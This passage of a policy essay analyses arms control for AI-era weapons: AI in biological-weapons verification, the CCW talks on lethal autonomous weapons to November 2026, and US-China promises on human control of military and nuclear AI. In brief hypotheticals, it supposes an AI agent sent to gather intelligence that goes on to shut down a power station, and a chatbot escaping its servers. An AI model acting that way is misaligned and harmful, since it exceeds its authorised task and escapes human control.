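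Very little followed the speech. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, looked for the plan behind it and found no fact sheet or working paper (The Trench, *A very thin gruel, indeed*, 2026). In December 2025, at a lunchtime event in Geneva called *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), senior State Department official Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The speakers avoided an audience member's questions about how anyone would ensure that an AI verification system worked.

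The official meeting that the event accompanied opened and closed on the same day after Russia raised procedural objections (Guthrie, 2025, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*). Russia raised these objections despite its praise for verification.

AI could plausibly make some of the VEREX measures cheaper. The experts of 1993 listed the monitoring of publications and exports, which a language model could do on a scale no team of analysts could match. It might detect that a research group stopped publishing on plague just as its institute bought new fermenters. That would be a reason to inspect the institute, but there are still no inspectors. Governments would also have to trust whoever built the system and chose its data. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that specialists disagree about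 how useful AI would be, that none expects it to solve the verification problem alone, and that some increasingly doubt whether true verification is possible at all. Fluegel still wanted diplomats to exploit Trump's interest before it faded.

### What the norm achieved

Even so, few countries seem to have acquired biological weapons. Guthrie considers this an underlying success of the BWC and writes that the treaty had "a major part to play" in it. By 2025 the treaty had 189 parties (Guthrie, 2025), and no government today openly claims to own biological weapons or to have a right to them.

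The number of parties is weak evidence that the treaty works, since the Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret programmes while they were parties. Iraq ran one after signing but before ratifying. No one can observe how many programmes there would have been without the BWC, and the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' own drawbacks. Nixon gave up biological weapons before the BWC existed, and other governments may have avoided them because germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them.

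The cheats' behaviour is somewhat better evidence. Soviet leaders hid their programme behind a drug company and lied about Sverdlovsk for more than a decade, and Russia still denies what Yeltsin admitted. They evidently expected exposure to harm them. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful, because a government that denies having a weapon cannot openly threaten anyone with it. That loss would be smaller for an AI system that carries out cyberattacks, because states often prefer not to admit to such attacks.

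## Autonomous weapons: the Geneva talks, 2014 to 2026

Governments agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons, though they have never agreed on how to check compliance. They have not yet agreed to ban autonomous weapons, which the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed since 2014. The parties now have a common description of these weapons and a list of what rules might contain, but they have not decided whether the rules should be binding.

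### From informal talks to a draft text

The talks began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter asking for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. In December 2016, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) gives the group's later mandate.

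The GGE is made up of delegations from whichever CCW parties choose to attend, not a panel of scientists as its name suggests. The delegations include lawyers, military officers and engineers. The Red Cross and campaign groups may speak, but only governments can agree or object. Delegates must follow their governments' instructions, even if they find an opposing technical argument convincing.

By the end of the GGE's summer 2018 session, 26 countries supported a complete ban, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. The campaigner Mary Wareham named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of formal negotiations. In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles, which created no legal obligations. One principle was that people stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability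 cannot pass to a machine.

At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, a majority of the 125 parties wanted curbs of some kind, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. *Killer Robots* (2021), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, counted 40 countries in favour of new law and mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but few countries supported it. The conference settled for ten days of further talks in 2022.

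In November 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed document, so states that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as draft articles, and states that opposed one could treat them as guidelines. This incompletely theorised agreement about procedure let both sides continue the talks, but it postponed the main dispute, over whether to have a treaty, for three years.

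The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The GGE held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of supporting states passed 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African states and others joined. By August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties among the supporters, just over half.

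### What the draft would ban and what it would regulate

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This description is based on what the weapon does, so it excludes a drone whose pilot picks every target, and it does not require AI. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), some autonomous weapons work without AI.

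The draft had two tiers. States would ban weapons and uses that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and would regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, discussed the July 2026 version in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC considered one first-tier prohibition especially important, which would bar anyone from using an autonomous weapon if they could not anticipate and limit the effects of the attack as the law requires.

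Weapons in the second tier would need testing in realistic and varied conditions, and their targeting functions would have to be adequately predictable and reliable. They would also need "context appropriate human judgment and control", in the words of the draft quoted by ThePrint in March 2026. Delegations had spent much of the September 2025 session arguing about what this phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

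Context matters because the same error rates can produce very different results in different places. Suppose the software on a drone recognises 95% of the tanks it sees and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. Over a desert with ten tanks and 20 lorries, it would on average target 9.5 tanks and 0.2 lorries. Over a town with ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would still target 9.5 tanks on average, but also ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles. A commander might reasonably let the drone work alone in the desert but insist on approving each strike in the town.

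Requiring a person to approve every shot would be simpler, but it would rule out the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor often has no time to approve each burst. Under the flexible wording, somebody has to decide what each context requires, and Russia wants every state to decide for itself.

The ICRC thought the July draft was a good enough basis for negotiations but wanted two more restrictions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because software would struggle to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The other, which earlier drafts had contained, would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a lawful target during the journey and is protected afterwards, but it looks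 the same throughout.

### What the GGE cut in its last week

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, delegations discussed the result at a meeting to prepare the next Review Conference. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and several other delegates listed what they had lost.

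| Subject | Drafts of summer 2026 | Final report, as delegations described it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | No such ban |
| Human role | Judgement and control, with practical measures | Requirement kept, with less practical guidance |
| Design | Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | These requirements removed; a reference to reducing bias kept |
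| Later changes to a weapon | New legal review | Removed |
| Accountability | People and states stay responsible | Kept |

The delegations disagreed on whether the two tiers had survived. France and Spain said that they had. Cuba regretted the loss of the two-tier approach, and Brazil called the language on prohibitions "diluted". The United Nations transcript also shows that the ICRC, Brazil, Norway and the United States all described the final requirement as "control and human judgment". Because "human" modifies only "judgment" in this phrase, a lawyer could argue that software may exercise some of the control. Delegations may not have intended this, but negotiators who spend three years on a phrase usually notice such ambiguities.

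During the session, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a treaty.

The remaining text still went further than anything the GGE had agreed before. The American delegate praised the agreed description of the weapons, which had "long eluded" the group. On accountability, however, the report mostly repeats the 2019 principle. The ICRC's delegate said the group had restated general rules without turning them into guidance for the people who develop and use the weapons.

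Like VEREX, the group of government experts that studied checks on biological weapons in the early 1990s, the GGE reached consensus by leaving the political decision to others. VEREX was still able to identify which measures would help. The GGE removed the measures that would have burdened the military powers most, so its consensus is weaker evidence that a treaty is achievable.

### Where the main states stand

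| State | What it asked for in September 2026 | View of a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Several years' work on how existing law applies | Opposed |
| Russia | More discussion and no new restrictions | Opposed |
| Israel | Further discussion under whatever mandate the parties agree | Opposed |
| India | Time to deliberate, only within the CCW | Opposed negotiations in 2021; non-committal in 2026 |
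| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | Has supported a ban on use, for a narrow class of weapons |
| Ukraine | Did not speak in this debate | Reportedly supported or would accept one |

The United States wants the GGE to explain how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and to let states exchange information about their practice voluntarily. Its delegate suggested subgroups on legal and technical questions, more sessions each year and a multiyear mandate. American planners have an obvious military reason not to hurry. As The Seattle Times reported in 2021, these weapons could keep soldiers out of danger and make decisions faster than people can.

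Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He said that autonomous weapons offered big advantages and could reduce wartime harm to people the law protects. He also insisted that the CCW is the only proper place to discuss them. Keeping the talks there benefits Russia because it can block any CCW decision.

India also prefers the CCW but gave more reasons. Its delegate said that states live in "different security realities", that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise a technology, and that parallel sets of rules would fragment the law. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and a treaty that either of them ignored would leave it worse off. India does not object to common standards as such, since it also asked the Review Conference to endorse the GGE's elements.

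Israel's delegate said only that the GGE's report left open the legal form of any rules and that Israel would keep talking. He gave no reasons for opposing a treaty. Human Rights Watch had named Israel in 2021 among the states investing heavily in military AI.

China's support for a ban is narrower than it sounds. Human Rights Watch's list of 2021 describes it as "on use only", so China would remain free to develop and make the weapons. In a working paper of 2022, China also listed five features of an unacceptable weapon:

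- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its operation;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, targets or circumstances;
- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, almost any army could avoid it by adding an off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so China would give up very little by accepting the ban. At the September meeting, China's delegate spoke for under a minute and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

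Ukraine has stronger reasons than most states to want these weapons. Both sides in its war with Russia jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and Ukrainian companies have built drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen. A drone that also chose its own target would be more autonomous but would use much of the same technology. Even so, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol in November. Ukraine may have wanted to stay close to its European partners. It also risked little, because Russia was sure to object.

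Press reports conflict on France, Germany and Britain. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing NPR, put France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Their September statements were more cautious. France said a new mandate "could" be for negotiations, but also said it would work towards a mandate that every state would accept. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" and did not mention legal force. Britain asked for a new mandate with broad support and did not mention a treaty. In September, all three wanted the work to continue, and none made a binding rule a condition.

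### Votes in the General Assembly

Objecting is harder in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and opponents have to vote no in public. In December 2023 the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Russia and India voted against it, while China and Israel abstained. India again objected that the Assembly would create a process parallel to the CCW.

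The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution went further, calling on CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". This time the United States voted against it, as Russia and Israel did. In an October 2026 vote in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC statement quoted by A News. Despite the large majority, such resolutions create no obligation for the states that voted against them.

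### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference every five years. Before the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree on a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

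Russia held up the first day by refusing the agenda. It demanded that observers such as the ICRC speak only at the end of the session, and no other state backed it, according to IBTimes UK. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

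The delegations finished at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing a Swiss broadcaster, reports that they replaced it with "develop", while the Los Angeles Times reports "elaborate". The French *élaborer* can mean either, so the two accounts probably describe the same compromise.

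The conference gave the GGE two years to work out an instrument and recommend its legal force. A binding protocol is one of the options. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the glass could be half full or half empty.

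The three main mandates since 2021 give some idea of how far the talks have moved.

| Decision | What the GGE was to produce | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Possible measures | Ten days in 2022 | Undecided |
| November 2023 | Elements of an instrument | Thirty days over three years | Undecided |
| November 2026 | An instrument, with advice on its legal force | Two years | Undecided |

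The task has become more concrete each time, so the campaigners' complaint that states agreed only to keep talking is a little unfair. Governments drafting a whole instrument will have to settle questions that they could leave open in a list of elements. But the last column has not changed in five years. The GGE works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can still prevent it from recommending a binding protocol in 2028, and a text written to win their approval may lose more of its content.

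Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules, and Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that Israel did too. Russia obstructed the meeting more openly, but press accounts that blame it alone for the outcome are incomplete. Without Russia, the meeting would probably still not have produced a mandate for a treaty.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States argue that the law already covers these weapons. Whatever weapon it uses, an army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. An officer who sends a drone into a crowded town is already breaking the law if the drone cannot tell a school bus from a troop carrier. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat the existing rules or ban weapons that could be used lawfully, some of which might make fewer mistakes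 than frightened soldiers.

This argument has some force. States that ignore the present rules would probably ignore a new protocol. Nobody knows how accurate future weapons will be, so a ban written today might outlaw a more accurate weapon in 2040.

The ICRC replies that general rules give too little guidance on autonomous weapons, because the user may not know what the weapon will strike, or when or where. Someone firing a rifle can judge whether the chosen target is lawful, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement in advance, and the situation may have changed by the time of the attack. With a specific rule, for example that the weapon may operate only for an hour in an area without civilians, a commander would know what precautions to take.

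Supporters of a treaty also point to a gap in accountability. The law places duties on people and states, but none on machines. If a weapon kills a family because its software misidentified a trailer, the commander may say that it passed its tests, the programmer that the army used it in the wrong place, and the manufacturer that it met the contract. The commander is still responsible in principle, but a court would have to establish what the commander knew about the weapon, which is hard if nobody can explain or reconstruct what it did. The removal of traceability and explainability from the GGE's text is therefore more serious than it might look.

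The CCW's own history weakens the claim that general law is enough. Its parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, evidently because they thought a specific ban would add something to the existing prohibition on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The comparison is limited because blinding lasers were a small category of weapon that armies could easily do without, while autonomy may spread through most of an army's equipment.

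Better drafting cannot resolve the moral objection to autonomous weapons. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology", according to KPBS. Someone who agrees with her would oppose even a weapon that never made a mistake, so Russia's argument that autonomous weapons reduce harm, even if true, does not resolve her objection.

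### Values or military advantage?

Both camps include democracies and dictatorships, so political values do not separate them. The main opponents of a binding rule in 2026 were the United States, Israel and Russia. The countries that Human Rights Watch listed as wanting new law in 2021 include Austria, Costa Rica and New Zealand, but also Cuba, Egypt and Kazakhstan.

Military interest explains the division better. The opponents make advanced weapons and expect to need them, while most of the supporters have little chance of leading in military AI. Pakistan is on the list of supporters and India was one of the four main opponents that year, which makes sense if Pakistan fears that its richer rival would win an arms race. South Korea, a democracy that faces a large hostile army, opposed negotiations in 2018 and still stressed in September 2026 that every major state should take part.

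The incentives on a battlefield resemble the prisoner's dilemma. Under heavy jamming, a drone that needs a person's approval may never attack, while one that chooses its own target still can. An army that requires human approval gains no protection from an enemy that doesn't. Each army might prefer that neither side used such weapons, but would still want them if the other had none.

Interests do not fully explain states' positions. France exports many weapons but was open to negotiations, and Ukraine's reported position is the opposite of what its needs at the front would suggest. The United States changed its votes between 2023 and 2025, although its military position had hardly changed. Two likely reasons are that the new administration had a lower opinion of international regulation and that the later resolution was more demanding. The American position in the CCW has been steadier, since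 the Biden administration also preferred a voluntary code in 2021.

Support for a treaty can also be insincere. A government that is confident the United States or Russia will object can back negotiations without expecting to give up any weapons. Diplomats suspected some delegations of this during the 2001 talks on biological weapons. China's position remains untested, because it has never had to accept or reject a finished text that banned weapons it wanted.

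The dispute over whether a machine may ever decide to kill is about values, but people disagree about it more within countries than between them. Governments with little to lose can easily adopt the ICRC's principle, so their speeches are poor evidence of how they would behave if they led in military AI.

### Could anyone check compliance?

Two drones may look identical even though one waits for a person to approve an attack and the other does not. The difference could be a single software setting, and an inspector would not know if the owner changed it after the inspection. Satellites made it possible to count missile launchers in 1972, but they could not detect a change in software.

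A News notes that even after an attack, public information does not always establish how far people were involved. A drone's wreckage shows what sensors it carried, but often not whether anyone gave the final order. The weapon's records might show this, if it kept any and nobody altered them. Requiring traceability would have been a first step towards such records, although armies would be reluctant to hand over data on their own attacks during a war.

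Some rules would be easier to check than others. If states banned autonomous weapons that target people, investigators who found one could check its software to see which targets it was programmed to recognise. In some cases, they could check a limit on how long a weapon may operate by examining its battery or fuel. They would have no similar test for "context-appropriate" control, because a government can always say that it judged the context differently.

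The United States and India have proposed voluntary exchanges of information, which would help governments learn from one another. These exchanges would not verify compliance, because each state would choose what to reveal, as it does in the yearly reports on biological laboratories.

### The route taken for landmines and cluster munitions

Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW, which requires consensus. They have done so twice before, first over anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996 CCW parties agreed on tighter restrictions but no ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. Negotiators completed the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one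 for the mines that protected South Korea, and withdrew when the others refused.

In Ottawa, 122 states signed the mine ban treaty. It took effect in March 1999, and more than 160 countries eventually joined. Its parties have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. States reached a treaty on cluster munitions the same way in 2008. Cluster munitions are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which don't explode at first and kill people later. More than 100 states belong to that treaty.

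The ICRC seems to have the landmine treaty in mind. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people covers those triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the words the landmine treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. In a sense a mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, since nobody decides whom it kills.

The United States, China, Russia and India joined neither treaty. Supporters argue that such treaties still affect outsiders by making a weapon disreputable. The United States, for example, used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. But this restraint did not hold in a major war. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both weapons on a large scale.

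A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers would probably achieve less than the landmine treaty did. Landmines do most of their harm in poor countries, long after the fighting, and many of the governments that joined that treaty had mines to give up. The most advanced autonomous weapons belong to the states that would stay out. At the September meeting, Singapore's delegate said that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities did not join. South Africa wants negotiations on binding rules but warned against moving them to another forum.

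Such a treaty could still do some good. KPBS reports that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, says individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some of these weapons. About a hundred governments could agree to ban the manufacture and sale of such weapons at home, making them somewhat harder to obtain. These governments would also have a finished text ready if a disaster changed minds in Washington or Moscow.

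Panama's delegate suggested an intermediate option, using Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate by August 2026 would be just enough, if all of them agreed to use this procedure. They could then start negotiating without American or Russian permission. But Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols the way they adopted the CCW itself, by consensus, so the objectors could still block the final text.

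States that join a ban may leave it when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they said they might need mines to stop an invasion.

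## Promises to keep humans in control of military AI

The American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in the same week that delegates in Geneva argued over the word "negotiate". By the American account, the presidents agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Rival powers have reached several such understandings since 2023, none of them legally binding.

### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

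Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during an Asia-Pacific summit. According to the White House summary, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's own summary contained the same commitment. The presidents signed nothing, although Werbach calls this a signed agreement. The matching summaries were still useful because neither side could later deny what its leader had said.

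The United States had wanted the promise for some time. In 2022 it had declared with Britain and France that people would control every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to make the same declaration. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva later that month for their first formal talks on AI but announced no agreement. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments had therefore almost stopped discussing nuclear weapons when Xi accepted the principle.

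There is no public evidence that the statement changed how either country runs its nuclear forces. American policy already required a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence law in December 2024, as a statement of policy, but some members had been proposing such a rule since 2023. China had not made the promise before, so Xi's promise was more informative than Biden's. But a Chinese leader seems to have little reason to hand this power to a machine, because the Communist Party closely guards its control of the armed forces.

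The wording also doesn't cover most of what AI might do in a nuclear crisis. On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds. If a program had done Petrov's job and passed the warning on, the Soviet Union would still have complied with the Lima statement, because its leaders would have decided whether to fire. But they would have had a few minutes to decide, without an officer telling them that the alarm was false.

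Armed forces are interested in using AI this way. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of America's nuclear forces, said that AI could help commanders make faster and better decisions but must never decide for them. The Lima statement does not say how much of the analysis a machine may do before the human decision becomes a formality.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

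President Trump met Xi on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in any military decision made with "SI", and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

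The Chinese account is different. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article attributes this to Xi alone, records no reply from Trump on the subject, and does not mention military AI. Xi's phrase could apply equally to a missile or to a chatbot that escapes from a company's servers.

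| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, by the American account | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or "major" military actions |
| Subject, by the Chinese account | The same | AI in general |
| Where the American account appeared | Official written summary | A television interview |
| What people must do | Control the decision | Be "involved" |

No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. Trump told reporters only that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He may have meant the same thing as Bessent, or a plan for later talks. Berkowitz's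 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the subject. China's official summary of the Shenzhen meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent's account of the agreement may still be accurate. Leaders often say more in private than their officials publish, and Beijing may not have wanted to commit its army in writing. But an outsider who wanted to hold China to the promise would have only an American cabinet secretary's word that China had made it.

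### What "involved" and "major" might mean

Bessent gave two versions of the rule in the same interview. The broader one would require people to be involved in *any* military decision that uses AI, even a single drone choosing a single lorry. The narrower one would apply only to *major* actions, so nearly all the weapons under discussion in Geneva could operate as before, because one drone strike is not a major military operation. Bessent's summary later in the interview, that no major operation should be "launched" without a person, points to the narrower version. The United States was also resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week, which fits the narrower version.

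"Involved" is a weak word because governments could read it in two very different ways, and neither is obviously wrong. On a loose reading, a general could approve an offensive and software could then propose 2,000 targets over a ten-hour day. One officer who had to confirm them all would have 18 seconds for each. People would have launched the operation and approved every strike, yet the officer could have checked very little. On a strict reading, someone with enough time and information must make each choice.

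Cyberattacks raise a further difficulty, because an AI agent that an officer sends into a foreign network to gather information might go on to shut down a power station. That would be a major operation that nobody had decided to launch.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do. Without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He supports the principle Bessent described, but he thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war, and that they should work these out "before paying a terrible price". Negotiators could also go through such scenarios one by one and ask whether each counts as major.

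Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has said how anyone would monitor the understanding. Monitoring it would be harder than monitoring drones, which investigators can recover from a battlefield. Only a command centre's records would show whether a person or a program began an operation, and no army lets its rival read those records.

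### The American declaration and the military AI summits

Other governments have made broader promises in larger groups. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. At that meeting, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and issued the final version that November.

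The Political Declaration is mostly about good management. Governments that endorse it agree to review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who operate the systems and test the systems throughout their lives. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon already had similar rules. The February draft included a promise to keep people in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but American officials removed it from the final version, perhaps because few of the governments they hoped to attract have nuclear weapons.

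| Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul, blueprint for action, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

India and Russia endorsed none of the four, and the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to The Hague. Ukraine endorsed the American declaration and the documents from Seoul and A Coruña. Of the five countries, only Ukraine is fighting for its survival with these weapons, so fear of losing a military advantage does not seem to stop a government from signing such a promise. Ukraine needs the goodwill of the governments that wrote the documents, and nothing in them would require it to stop using a drone.

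The documents became more detailed over time while the great powers dropped out. The Hague text called for responsible use in very general terms, and China accepted it. China declined the more specific Seoul blueprint, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi accepted that principle in Lima, so China did not object to the principle itself. It may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to deal directly with Washington and get something in return.

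The American absence from A Coruña is easier to explain, because Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But VOA also quotes him as saying in Shenzhen that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Strained relations between the United States and Europe also made some governments hesitate to sign a joint text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved fast.

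Trump seems to object more to large groups than to promises. He refused a text that 35 countries accepted, then welcomed one that he could make with Xi alone. An arrangement between the two countries that lead in AI is attractive because fewer parties have to agree on what it means. But India, Russia and Ukraine have no say in it and have promised nothing under it.

### The General Assembly on AI in nuclear command

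In late 2025 the UN General Assembly considered a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications systems. It asked nuclear-armed states to keep people in control of these systems and to say so in published policies. The resolution passed the Assembly's disarmament committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

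This looks odd because three of those four had promised human control in 2022. The Western powers could say that they already followed the principle and did not need the Assembly to tell them to. The resolution also went further than their promise to keep people in charge of decisions about using the weapons. It covered the whole system, including the software that carries messages and interprets warnings. All the nuclear powers keep their systems secret, and they tend to resist supervision by states without such weapons.

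The vote helps show what the promises mean. Because the resolution was not binding, a government that wanted only to reassure its rivals could have voted yes and given up little. By voting no, the four showed that they wanted to choose the wording themselves, and they probably also wanted to keep some freedom to use AI in steps before the final decision. Russia voted with its three main Western opponents, so differing values do not explain the no votes.

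### Are the promises too cheap to matter?

A government gives up nothing by promising to do what it already does. By that test, the Lima statement and the Political Declaration are worth little as limits on the United States. The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and President Putin issued at the wider summit in Shenzhen is open to the same complaint, and it does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text, which says that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

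Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, thinks the declaration should probably be dismissed. He points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same vow about nuclear war 41 years earlier. The history of that vow gives some support both for and against his view. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty two years after making it, though the vow was hardly the main reason. In January 2022 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty jointly repeated the vow. Within eight weeks Russia had invaded Ukraine and Putin had ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert.

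Defenders of such promises reply that the promises help each state predict what its rival will do. In the assurance game described earlier, a state does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. An American president who believes that China has automated its nuclear launch might strike early in a crisis for fear of a machine's mistake, but a president who believes that Xi would have to give the order has time to telephone him.

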